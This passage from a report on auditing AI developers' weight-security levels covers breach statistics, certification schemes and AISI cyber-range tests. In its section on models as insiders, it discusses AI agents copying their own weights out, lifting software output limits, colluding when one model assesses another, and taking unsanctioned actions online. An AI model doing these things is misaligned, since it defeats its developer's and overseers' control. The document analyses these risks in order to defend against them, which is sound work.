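Claims data also leave out many companies. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry research body, reports that 60–70% of companies with revenue above $1 billion in North America and Europe buy cyber insurance, compared with 5–10% of those with revenue below $10 million. Insurers may also refuse to cover companies without the basic controls, which would leave few of the worst-protected companies in the data.

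Finally, insurance claims data include only incidents that someone noticed. Ransomware gangs announce themselves to demand money, but a spy who copies a file and leaves may never appear in the data.

### Certified and audited companies

Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme that certifies five basic technical controls. In a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister said certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. A 2026 government press release cited the same figure as "proving it works".

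According to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the figure comes from the provider of the free insurance bundled with the certificate. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) cites an earlier figure of 80% and describes the comparison group as organisations with the same policy but no certificate. This comparison accounts for differences between policies, but not for differences in size, industry or diligence.

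Taken literally, the 92% figure means that uncertified organisations claim 12.5 times as often as certified ones. That is more than twice the ratio for hardening, the strongest single control in the 2023 broker study. Five controls together may well reduce claims more than one does, but self-selection probably explains part of the gap. The Record reported that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate, so the few that volunteer are unlikely to be typical.

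The basic Cyber Essentials certificate is a verified self-assessment, while the Plus version adds technical testing. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation* reports 27,027 certified organisations in the year to May 2023 and 8,407 Plus certificates. Comparing insurance claims between the two groups would help show whether independent testing adds anything, but the 92% figure combines them.

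The UK government also commissioned an independent evaluation of Cyber Essentials. According to the government's *Cyber Essentials scheme*, the evaluation concluded that the scheme protects organisations of all sizes. Some of the evidence is users' opinion. For example, CyberSmart reports that 80% of those surveyed agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. These answers don't measure breaches, and people who have paid for a certificate may be inclined to think well of it.

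The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* describes a case that partly avoids self-selection. St James's Place, a wealth management firm, required its partner businesses, careless and careful alike, to get the Cyber Essentials Plus certificate, and security incidents fell by around 80%. However, the NCSC doesn't mention a comparison group, so other changes over the same period could account for some of the fall.

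Audits of US companies provide weaker evidence, from a different kind of check. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, listed companies report on their internal controls over financial reporting, and at larger companies an outside auditor also gives an opinion. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018), a preprint, estimated that breaches were 2.88% less frequent when executives certified under section 302 that controls were effective. A negative report under section 404, which requires a fuller assessment, predicted an increase in breaches of about 8.5%. Negative findings were more informative than positive ones, as they tend to be with RAND's lists. But both effects are small, and the controls are meant to keep accounts accurate rather than to prevent theft.

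### The theft of a Microsoft signing key

Nearly all of these data are about criminals, roughly OC2 and OC3. The best evidence on state attackers comes from investigations of single cases, and one of the most detailed is about Microsoft.

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email at 22 organisations and in more than 500 personal accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, described the group as affiliated with China in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board reported that the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

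The attackers had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Such a key is used to create the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in, so anyone who holds it can pose as any user it covers. RAND lists this kind of attack as "secret material that undermines a protocol", and its sorting rule places controls against it at SL3.

Several protections existed on paper:

| What Microsoft had | What failed | RAND's closest measure |
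|---|---|---|
| A plan to retire the key in March 2021 and a manual process for replacing keys | Microsoft stopped replacing these keys in 2021 after a major outage, and no alert warned staff about old ones | SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171, which requires companies to manage cryptographic keys but sets no replacement interval |
| Separate keys for consumer and business accounts | A software flaw let the consumer key open business mailboxes | An SL3 red team with the design and code might have found the flaw |
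| A secure environment for signing keys | The attackers got the key, and Microsoft doesn't know how or when | Hardware modules that never release their secrets, an idea that SL5 extends to weights |
| Security checks on companies it acquired | An engineer from an acquired company joined the network with a compromised laptop in 2021 | SL3's stage of zero trust, under which being on the network doesn't make a device trusted |

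Microsoft suspects that the laptop led to the theft of the key, but it has no direct evidence and lacked the logs to settle the question. The State Department discovered the intrusion using extra logs it had paid for and an alert it had written itself.

The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable. Every measure it recommended for login systems was already in use at one or more major cloud providers, and the Board judged that each would have helped to prevent, limit or detect this intrusion. Google, for example, had reworked its login system to record many of the tokens it issues, so that it can recognise forgeries. The Board's findings support RAND's view that fairly ordinary controls matter even against states.

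However, the Board made that judgement in hindsight and about only one route of attack. Almost as soon as Microsoft cancelled the key, Storm-0558 began phishing the same mailboxes. The Identity Theft Resource Center estimates that simple measures such as multifactor authentication could have prevented more than 94% of data breaches in 2024, a figure the Geneva Association repeats. This estimate has a similar weakness, because blocking the route an attacker used doesn't necessarily stop an attacker who can try another. In the 2023 claims data, companies with broad multifactor authentication had only about 31% fewer incidents.

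The case also shows that an audit can be done correctly and still miss a serious gap. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that US government compliance rules "do not consistently require" sound management of keys and tokens. It recommended changes to FedRAMP, which RAND's SL4 benchmark draws on, and to SP 800-53, the basis of RAND's 2026 SL3 framework. An auditor of weight security should therefore test key management directly, including checking how old each active key is and who would notice a forged token. A thief with an AI developer's signing key might be able to pose as both people who must approve copying the weights.

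### Thefts from AI developers

The International AI Safety Report found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025. This finding covers all developers, whether or not they had claimed a security level, but it excludes later months and break-ins that did not reach the weights. The Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND counted happened before RAND published its levels, so neither company could have claimed one at the time.

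Suppose five developers had each claimed a level for two years without a known theft. Like ten failed attacks in a row, those ten developer-years would be consistent with a yearly chance of theft of up to 26%. If the public would learn of only half of all thefts, the limit rises to 52%. The public may learn of fewer than half, because nobody outside an AI developer has a log that would show someone copying the weights, whereas a customer in the Microsoft case could see unusual activity in its own mailboxes.

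### Which levels the evidence can support

The insurance and certification studies are mainly relevant to SL1 and SL2 because they measure protection against the kind of attacker expected at those levels. These attackers are mostly opportunists, who often move on when a target looks difficult. The studies give an auditor some reason, beyond the judgment of RAND's experts, to treat missing hardening or slow patching as a serious gap.

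The studies cover only part of the problem at SL3. They include attacks by criminal gangs, but most gangs want money and can get it from many victims, while a gang that wanted a particular model would have to keep attacking the developer that held it. The studies don't test controls specific to weights, such as output limits and caps on copying. They also don't separate insiders from other causes of breaches. The Geneva Association cites Verizon's estimate that human factors play a role in about 60% of breaches, but that figure combines deliberate misuse with phishing, stolen passwords and mistakes.

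No comparable statistics exist for SL4 and SL5, because states rarely announce what they have stolen and victims often don't know. An investigation like the one into Microsoft can show that a particular weakness was enough for a state to get in, but not that a developer without that weakness would have kept the state out.

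## How the levels age as attackers gain AI tools

In the insurance data and the Microsoft case, people did the skilled hacking work themselves. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by using software tools, can now do part of that work. RAND compiled its lists in 2024, so an auditor has to ask how much protection a level still provides once attackers have such agents.

### What stays fixed and what moves

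The definitions of the attacker classes stay the same from year to year. OC3 still means ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider. But the feasibility scores and control lists describe 2024. RAND asked its experts to score "current feasibility", warned that this might change substantially for some attacks, and wrote that the benchmarks would probably need corrections.

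AI tools also make the definitions ambiguous. Suppose ten criminals with $1 million use agents to do the work of 100 people. By headcount and money, they are an OC3 operation. But RAND's definition covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" such a team, which suggests that a gang with OC4 capability belongs in OC4. If attackers are classified by headcount and money, SL3 still means protection against criminal gangs, but the 2024 list may no longer provide it. Classifying them by capability means the list may still stop the attackers RAND had in mind, but some real gangs no longer count as OC3. An auditor should classify by headcount and money and say so, because people who rely on an SL3 claim want to know about the gangs that exist today.

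### What cheap labour buys

An OC4 operation has 100 people for a year, or about 200,000 working hours. A gang of ten working for six months has about 10,000, so it would need AI agents to supply the other 190,000 to match OC4 on labour alone.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, has measured what such agents cost to run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of $168 and 15.4 hours per attack for one recent model, or about $11 an hour. If an hour of running time replaced an hour of skilled work, the missing hours would cost about $2.1 million, twice the OC3 budget. If the agent worked twice as fast as a person, they would cost about $1 million. Nobody knows how much skilled work an hour of running time actually replaces, but the gap between the classes is small enough for a modest improvement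 in agents to close it.

AI agents can give a criminal gang more labour, but not a state's legal cover, intercepted communications or soldiers for an armed break-in. Of the attack vectors that RAND rated infeasible for all attackers below OC4, model extraction and side-channel attacks look the most likely to become feasible with AI tools, because much of the work is computation and analysis. Most of the others need people on site, a lot of money or influence over an organisation.

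A level's list of controls can also become outdated even if no attack vector moves to a different level. Ten vectors score exactly 2 for OC3, which means a 20–40% chance of success against an average company. If AI agents raised that chance to 60–80%, RAND's rule would leave the controls at the same levels, but the attacks would succeed about twice as often.

Update deadlines already show this ageing. At SL3, RAND's example deadlines for critical updates are two or seven days, depending on the system. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on AI developers' internal models, the time between discovering a flaw and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that in December 2026 the NCSC advised organisations to deal with flaws in internet-facing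 systems within hours. A developer could therefore meet RAND's example deadlines and still update too slowly.

### What the 2026 tests measured

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, where the model must carry out a 32-step attack to take control of the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average.

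A newer version of the same model completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, that difference could be due to chance, but the newer version also completed a second range that the older one had failed to complete.

The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended network. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zero Energy has much stronger controls, and AISI did not plant a way in. The NCSC reviewed the design and did not find a complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

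AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on December 1 that the two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

| Model | Range | Attempts solved | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Not given |
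| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

Twelve successes in a row imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on this range. The models also found a route that a national security agency had missed, which suggests that design reviews can miss routes that attackers with AI tools would find.

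AISI separately tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take human experts. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

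AISI doesn't treat the trend as a forecast. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and it has few human timings for those. The newest models solve nearly all six, even though AISI caps their computing to keep results comparable, so these tasks can no longer measure the limits of what the models can do.

### What the ranges leave out

None of these tests shows that an agent could steal a developer's weights. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond, and one important Windows defence was off. A router error also let the models reach internal systems directly, though they had no login credentials. The goal was administrator control of the research systems, so the models didn't have to move terabytes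 of data past an output limit.

These conditions made the attack easier, but AISI still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks the models can probably do more than it observed, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The NCSC is more cautious, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that it said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

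The results matter most for RAND's lower levels, because both ranges involve digital attacks on company networks and RAND's rule places most such attack vectors between SL1 and SL3. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run, an OC1 amateur's $1,000 budget would pay for five runs and an OC2 professional's $10,000 budget would pay for 59. The main obstacle for both attackers is getting a model without safeguards.

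That obstacle may not last. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them without the developer's restrictions. These models trail the best ones by four to six months, and Help Net Security reports that the NCSC expects them to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. The SL1 and SL2 lists may therefore go out of date sooner than the SL4 list, which mostly covers attacks that need more than hacking skill.

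### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix their own flaws. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a contest for automated systems that do this. In the final round, whose results were announced in August 2025, the seven teams found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43, leaving 27 unpatched. Each fix cost about $152, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. A year earlier, teams had found 37% of the flaws.

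Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, thinks defenders will eventually have the advantage. In The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*, he predicts "quite a painful correction" first, because AI will reveal more flaws than organisations can handle. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, said in November 2026 that AI let attackers exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale but had not produced new ways to attack. If he is right, a developer that has thoroughly implemented the basic controls has less to fear than one with old weaknesses.

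Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout worries more about speed. He argues in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that security teams working at human speed will struggle against attackers who find and exploit flaws at machine speed. Forescout has a commercial interest in automated defence, but the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation is shrinking, which supports his argument.

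Frontier AI developers are better placed than most defenders because they get the strongest models first and can use them without restrictions. This gives them a head start of roughly four to six months over attackers who depend on open-weight models, but a much smaller one over a state with advanced models of its own. RAND's SL3 benchmark already requires ongoing penetration testing, so an auditor can check whether the developer uses its newest model for this and how quickly it fixes the vulnerabilities the model finds.

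### When the insider is a model

RAND wrote about insiders with people in mind, giving company employees as its example. By 2026, developers also had to consider their own models as potential insiders. That August, after frontier models under evaluation took unsanctioned actions on the open internet, the NCSC said that relying on detection after the event "will not be enough".

*Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a model used inside a company could become an insider threat, for example by trying to copy itself outside the company. Some internal models have no safeguards, and researchers train others to misbehave in order to study the behaviour. Some also have access to the systems that train and run other models.

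RAND's levels only partly cover the threat of a model copying its own weights elsewhere. They concern any theft or copying of weights, but none of the five attacker classes describes a model that does this itself. Such a model has no budget, it may run as thousands of copies at once, and RAND's experts never estimated its chances of success. Evidence that a developer can stop a disgruntled employee therefore doesn't show that it can stop its own AI agents, and an auditor should treat these as separate claims.

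Many of the controls would still help. A model can read the file that holds its weights only if the developer's systems give it a tool that can, so restricting the model's access matters as much as restricting staff access.

| RAND's control | Effect on a model acting as an insider | What the auditor should add |
|---|---|---|
| Output limits (SL3 and SL4) | Still slow down theft, because the file is just as large | Check that agents can't change the limit |
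| Restricted interfaces to the weights (SL3) | Still work if agents have no other route | List every tool and permission that agents have |
| Caps on people with access (SL3) | Miss agents, which aren't people | Count agent accounts and name a person responsible for each |
| Multiparty authorisation (SL3) | Fails if agents can supply both approvals | Require two people to approve in person or with physical keys |
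| Staff screening (SL3) | Doesn't apply | Ask for tests of the model's behaviour before internal use |
| Automated attempts to move data out (SL4) | Closely resemble the threat | Repeat them with the developer's most capable model |

How an output limit is enforced matters more when the insider is a model. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes network-level limits on outgoing data, whereas SL4 requires limits enforced in hardware. An agent with administrator rights might be able to lift a limit set in software. The essay also warns that if a developer uses AI to assess its internal models, the models might collude. An auditor should therefore not accept one model's approval of another as independent evidence.

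### Dating a finding

An auditor should name the exact edition of the list, since RAND has published two editions for SL3 and the SL5 standard is still at version 0.1.

The finding also needs a date and an expiry date. Even if the controls were in place on the day of the audit and the developer changes nothing, the conclusion that they would stop a gang can become false as gangs become more capable. In December 2026, the NCSC told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, including some that were only 11 months old. The yearly audits that Illinois will require could therefore leave readers relying on outdated conclusions for part of each year.

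It is reasonable to rely on an auditor's conclusion about how well a developer can resist attacks for up to six months. Open-weight models take about that long to catch up with the best closed models, so by then many attackers will probably have tools as good as the best available on the day of the audit.

A fixed date isn't enough by itself, because even AISI misjudged how long its own range would last. The auditor should also state which events would require a reassessment before the expiry date:

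- RAND or another body publishes a new edition of the list.
- A credible test shows a model doing something that the audit assumed the named attacker couldn't do.
- An open-weight model matches the strongest model that the auditor took into account.
- The developer starts using a more capable model internally, or gives its agents new access to systems that hold weights.
- The developer moves weights to a new provider or type of hardware.
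- Someone gains unauthorised access, even without reaching the weights. In April 2026, for example, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview.

A new edition may require only a comparison of the two lists, while a break-in calls for fresh tests of the affected controls.

For an SL3 claim, the auditor could then write that the developer had every control in RAND's 2024 benchmark on December 1, 2026. The auditor could also conclude that, under the stated assumptions, an attack by ten professionals with $1 million and the AI tools available that day would more likely than not have failed. The auditor would add that this second conclusion doesn't cover the developer's own agents and expires on June 1, 2027, or earlier if one of the listed events occurs.

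## Certification schemes whose levels name an attacker

Other organisations defined security levels by the attacker they should stop before RAND did. IEC 62443 does something similar for industrial control systems, Common Criteria for IT products and the Essential Eight for Australian government networks. All three are old enough for their weaknesses to be known.

### IEC 62443 and the three meanings of a level

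IEC 62443 is a family of international standards for the systems that run factories, power stations and water plants. RAND mentioned it in 2024 as a prescriptive framework. IEC 62443 labels its four security levels SL1 to SL4, as RAND does with its own levels, so a developer that claims "SL3" should name the scheme. The table uses the summary in *IEC 62443 Standard*, a manual from the industrial equipment maker Schneider Electric, and adds the nearest RAND class.

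| IEC level | Attacker | Skills | Resources | Nearest RAND class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | None | An individual | None |
| 2 | Cybercriminal or hacker | General | Low; one isolated person | OC1 and OC2 |
| 3 | Hacktivist or terrorist | Specific to industrial systems | Moderate; a hacker group | OC3 |
| 4 | Nation state | Specific to industrial systems | Extended; teams from several disciplines | OC4 and OC5 |

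These descriptions contain no headcounts or budgets, and people who explain the standard disagree about which level covers criminals. Schneider Electric puts cybercrime at level 2, while OT Security Notes (2026), a set of teaching notes, puts organised crime and targeted ransomware at level 3. RAND's figures for people, time and money leave less room for such disagreement.

IEC 62443 defines what a level describes more carefully than RAND does. The target level is the one the owner wants, the capability level is the one a product could support when configured properly, and the achieved level is the one the running system has. Security company SEQRED's guide *IEC 62443* says that the manufacturer declares the capability level and that the achieved level is "the one you verify".

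According to the IEC, the owner divides the site into zones, which are groups of equipment that share a level of risk, and conduits, which are the connections between them. Each zone and conduit gets its own target. Within a zone, the level is a vector, or list of scores, for seven groups of requirements, according to itemis' *IEC 62443*. The groups are identification and authentication, control over what users may do, system integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, response to events, and availability.

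Suppose a developer claims SL3 for a model whose weights are in three places. In IEC terms, using invented results, the claim might look like this:

| Zone | Target | Capability | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight storage | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Research cluster | 3 | 3 | 2, because one debugging tool bypasses the output limit |
| Rented cloud servers | 3 | 3, according to the provider | Unknown; the provider refused an inspection |

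The developer's claim is true as a target and possibly as a capability, but the auditor has confirmed it for only one zone. The full vector for the research cluster might be 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 3, 1, where the 2 is for restricted data flow and the 1 is for availability. The low availability level matters little here because RAND's levels don't cover outages.

The seven groups of requirements in IEC 62443 would need changing before anyone used them for model weights. They describe technical functions, so a company whose staff were easy to bribe could score 3 on all of them. The standard covers staff mainly in a separate part on the owner's security management. Scoring a company on each of RAND's nine categories of attack would work better because one of them, human intelligence, includes bribing staff.

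As with RAND's benchmarks, meeting the requirements listed in IEC 62443 doesn't prove that a system would withstand the attacker its level names. A system achieves level 3 by meeting the requirements for that level, and nobody has to show that a hacker group would fail to get in.

Product certificates widen the gap between certified and actual security because they cover only a product's capability. The ISA Security Compliance Institute's *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) describes ISASecure, a programme that certifies off-the-shelf products. A buyer can install a certified product and leave its protections switched off. The 62443 standard also defines an achieved level, which covers the protection actually in place, but someone has to pay for an inspection to establish it.

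The institute recommends level 2 as the minimum because level 1 covers only casual or coincidental misuse. Its members include suppliers and certification bodies as well as plant owners, so some of them would profit from stricter certification. Even so, a level that assumes nobody is attacking on purpose is hard to defend, when even RAND's lowest level, SL1, assumes an amateur attacker.

### Common Criteria and the price of an attack

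Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying IT products such as smartcards, firewalls and operating systems. The vendor writes a "security target", which states the product's exact version and configuration, the threats it should counter and assumptions about its surroundings. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product, and a certification body, often part of a government, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

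The scheme separates two of the conditions that an argument for resistance depends on, correctness and sufficiency. *Developer intro to CC* (2024), from the product evaluation company atsec, quotes the standard's distinction. Controls are correct if they work as claimed, and sufficient if they would counter the threats when working as claimed. An auditor who confirms only that a developer's output limit works has shown correctness. To show sufficiency, the auditor would also have to establish that a working limit of 1% a year stops a criminal gang.

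To test resistance, the laboratory looks for attacks and works out how much effort each would take. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) scores each attack on five factors and adds up the points, with a higher total meaning a harder attack.

A hypothetical attack targets a tamper-resistant module that holds the key to a set of encrypted weights. It requires an expert, three weeks with the module, specialised laboratory equipment, and design documents that the vendor shares only under a confidentiality agreement.

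| Factor | Range of points | This attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (critical) | Restricted documents | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (difficult) | Moderate | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built tools) | Specialised | 4 |
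| **Total** | **0 to 57** | | **21** |

The laboratory then looks up the total for the easiest attack that works:

| Points for the easiest attack | Attack potential needed | Product resists attackers with | Highest component it can meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | No rating | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic potential | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic potential | AVA_VAN.3 |
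| 20–24 | High | Moderate potential | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High potential | AVA_VAN.5 |

The standard calls vulnerability analysis AVA_VAN and divides it into five grades, or components. If 21 points is the lowest score for any attack the laboratory finds, the module can meet AVA_VAN.4 but not AVA_VAN.5. If an AI agent then cuts the analysis needed for that attack from three weeks to four days, the score for time falls from 4 points to 1 and the total falls to 18, so the module no longer qualifies for AVA_VAN.4. The scoring method shows that the unchanged module has become easier to attack, which a list of its controls would not show.

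To get these scores, a laboratory must attack the product itself at every grade, up to the claimed attack potential. At the lowest grade, it searches public sources for likely flaws and tries to exploit them. It also analyses the design from AVA_VAN.2 upwards, and the implementation, such as source code, from AVA_VAN.3 upwards.

*Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, issued by FMV, the Swedish defence agency that runs the country's certification body, says an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation would not consider attacks that need Moderate attack potential or more. The evaluator does have to report to the certification body any remaining vulnerabilities in Enhanced-Basic, the category just above the claim.

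### Where the points stop working

The scale stops short of RAND's strongest attackers. An attack that takes four months and experts in several fields scores 13 + 8 = 21 before the laboratory adds anything for knowledge, access or equipment. An OC3 operation could provide roughly that much time and expertise. If the attack takes a year, the score is 19 + 8 = 27, which is already Beyond High. A product can therefore pass the highest component even if the laboratory knows that an OC4 operation, with 100 people and a full year, could break it. OC5 adds 900 people and more years, but these add no points to the score.

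Insiders are a problem too. In the example, 7 of the 21 points are for getting the documents and access to the module, so an employee who already has both would face only the remaining 14. Security targets also often assume that administrators are trustworthy, which would exclude from the evaluation one of the two groups that SL3 is supposed to stop.

The method also works best for attacks on a single device. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body for secure chips and devices, notes in slides for its attack experts that multi-part attacks are "not really considered". A weight thief would typically need several steps, such as phishing an engineer, taking over an administrator's account and getting past an output limit. Adding up the points for each step would count the same experts several times, while scoring only the hardest step would ignore the others.

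Smartcard evaluators use a variant that scores finding an attack separately from repeating it. Time counts for up to 6 points when finding the attack and up to 10 when repeating it. Scoring repetition separately is useful for bank cards, because a criminal who can break one card slowly is much less dangerous than one who can break thousands. A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, so the distinction makes less sense there.

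### What a certificate leaves out

A Common Criteria certificate covers a product in the configuration that its security target describes, not the companies that make or use the product. An AI developer could buy a certified module, connect it to a server that any researcher can query, and still truthfully say that its hardware is certified.

Updates can also force a customer to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a safer version without a certificate, because a product fixed after the evaluation is no longer exactly the one the laboratory tested. GlobalPlatform points out that smartcards often can't receive updates, while connected devices often get regular patches. The European Union's version of the scheme tries to address the problem by requiring vendors to handle vulnerabilities in order to keep a certificate.

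Vendors have long complained that evaluations are expensive and take months. One response is to fix the time in advance. *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), from the European standards body CEN, estimates the work needed for each task and still includes an attack-potential calculation. The vendor knows what it will pay for, but a laboratory that stops after a set number of days may miss an attack that takes longer to find.

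The 2022 edition of the standard describes two approaches, specification-based and attack-based evaluation (ISO/IEC, 2022). In a specification-based evaluation, the laboratory runs tests that the scheme has set in advance, which makes results more comparable between laboratories. In an attack-based evaluation, the laboratory has more freedom to look for weaknesses nobody listed. An auditor of weight security faces much the same choice between checking a developer against RAND's benchmarks and testing it against RAND's definitions of the levels.

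The vendor usually pays the laboratory, so a laboratory that finds too many vulnerabilities may lose business. The certification body reviews the laboratory's work, which discourages lenient testing because a laboratory that passes bad products could lose its licence. But reviewers mostly see the attacks the laboratory reports, so they are less likely to notice one it never tried.

Even conscientious evaluation laboratories miss flaws. In 2024, the French company NinjaLab showed that it could copy YubiKey 5 hardware security keys by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. The flaw was in a code library for Infineon's security chips, and NinjaLab said it had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 top-level Common Criteria evaluations. Those evaluations used similar methods, so they were far from 80 independent tests. An attacker would need physical access to the key and about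 $11,000 worth of equipment, which is well within OC3's budget. The keys still resist phishing, so the flaw is no reason to drop them from SL2.

### The Essential Eight and the weakest strategy

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, takes a simpler approach. ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017) covers eight strategies:

- patching applications
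- patching operating systems
- multifactor authentication
- restricting administrator privileges
- controlling which applications can run
- restricting Microsoft Office macros
- hardening user applications
- regular backups

Level Zero signifies weaknesses. The other levels correspond to the attacker's "tradecraft", meaning tools and techniques, and to how selectively the attacker chooses targets. At Level One, attackers use widely available tools against any victim they can find. At Level Two, they spend more time on a target and can get around weak multifactor authentication. Level Three attackers rely much less on public tools and work around a particular organisation's defences, for example by stealing login tokens.

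ASD tells organisations to think about tradecraft "rather than which malicious actors" they want to stop, because a capable group may use advanced methods on one target and basic ones on another. This avoids a weakness in RAND's titles, which can suggest that a state always uses advanced methods. ASD is also blunter than RAND about its top level, saying that Level Three "will not stop" attackers who are willing and able to invest enough time, money and effort. The scheme has no level for OC4 or OC5.

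An organisation's overall level is that of its least mature strategy. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) reports that the share of federal entities reaching Level Two on a single strategy ranged from 34% for multifactor authentication to 81% for macros, but only 22% reached it on all eight.

That 22% is also surprisingly high, since multiplying the percentages would give less than 1% if the eight strategies were independent. The same organisations evidently tend to do well on several strategies at once, which is evidence that controls cluster in well-run organisations.

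The overall share at Level Two was 25% in 2023, 15% in 2024 and 22% in 2025. ASD attributes the drop mainly to tougher requirements it introduced in November 2023. For multifactor authentication, where the new rules required a type that resists phishing, the share fell from 54% to 23% in a year. Chris Horlyck of ASD conceded in iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years* that such changes had made organisations' security seem to get worse when it had not. ASD had a good reason to tighten the requirements, since attackers had improved. But a reader who saw only "Level Two" in both years would not know that the requirements had changed.

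### What auditors found behind the claims

ASD's percentages come mostly from a survey in which entities report on themselves. The ANAO, Australia's national audit office, has checked some of these self-assessments under the government's wider security policy, which at the time required four of the eight strategies.

In an audit of 2018–19 claims, three entities had said they fully implemented at least one of the four strategies. The claims by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and by the Attorney-General's Department, which administered the policy, were wrong, while the Future Fund's was accurate. None of the seven entities whose implementation the ANAO examined had fully implemented all four.

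The ANAO later looked at entities' claims to have reached "managing", the level the policy required. iTnews' *Fed govt cyber resilience unchanged since last year* reports that five of 18 entities claimed it, but only one had appropriate evidence. iTnews' *Cyber basics still beyond fed gov as Essential Eight mandate looms* reports that in a later round, two of 19 claimed it and both could prove it.

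| ANAO review | Entities making the claim | Claims the ANAO supported |
|---|---|---|
| At least one strategy fully implemented, 2018–19 | 3 | 1 |
| "Managing", 18 entities | 5 | 1 |
| "Managing", 19 entities | 2 | 2 |

In total, auditors supported 4 of 10 claims. The sample is small and could include the same entity twice, and a control may exist even where evidence for it is missing. Still, these were public bodies that knew they might be audited, and they had less commercial reason to exaggerate than an AI developer has.

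Most claims were never audited. The ANAO found that the agencies in charge had no process for verifying self-assessments. When it recommended one, the Attorney-General's Department agreed only "in principle". In New South Wales, the state's cybersecurity office had not audited any agency's self-assessment, according to iTnews' *Cyber Security NSW takes maturity assessments at face value*.

Compensating controls have also caused problems. ASD accepts them if they give equivalent protection, and an organisation with documented exceptions may still be awarded its level. In June 2026, the ANAO reported on the department that runs the Australian Parliament's network, which has 4,817 users. IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight* says that seven of the eight strategies fell below the required standard. The department had relied on compensating controls that didn't adequately cover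 all its systems, according to Cyber Daily, and it agreed with all the findings.

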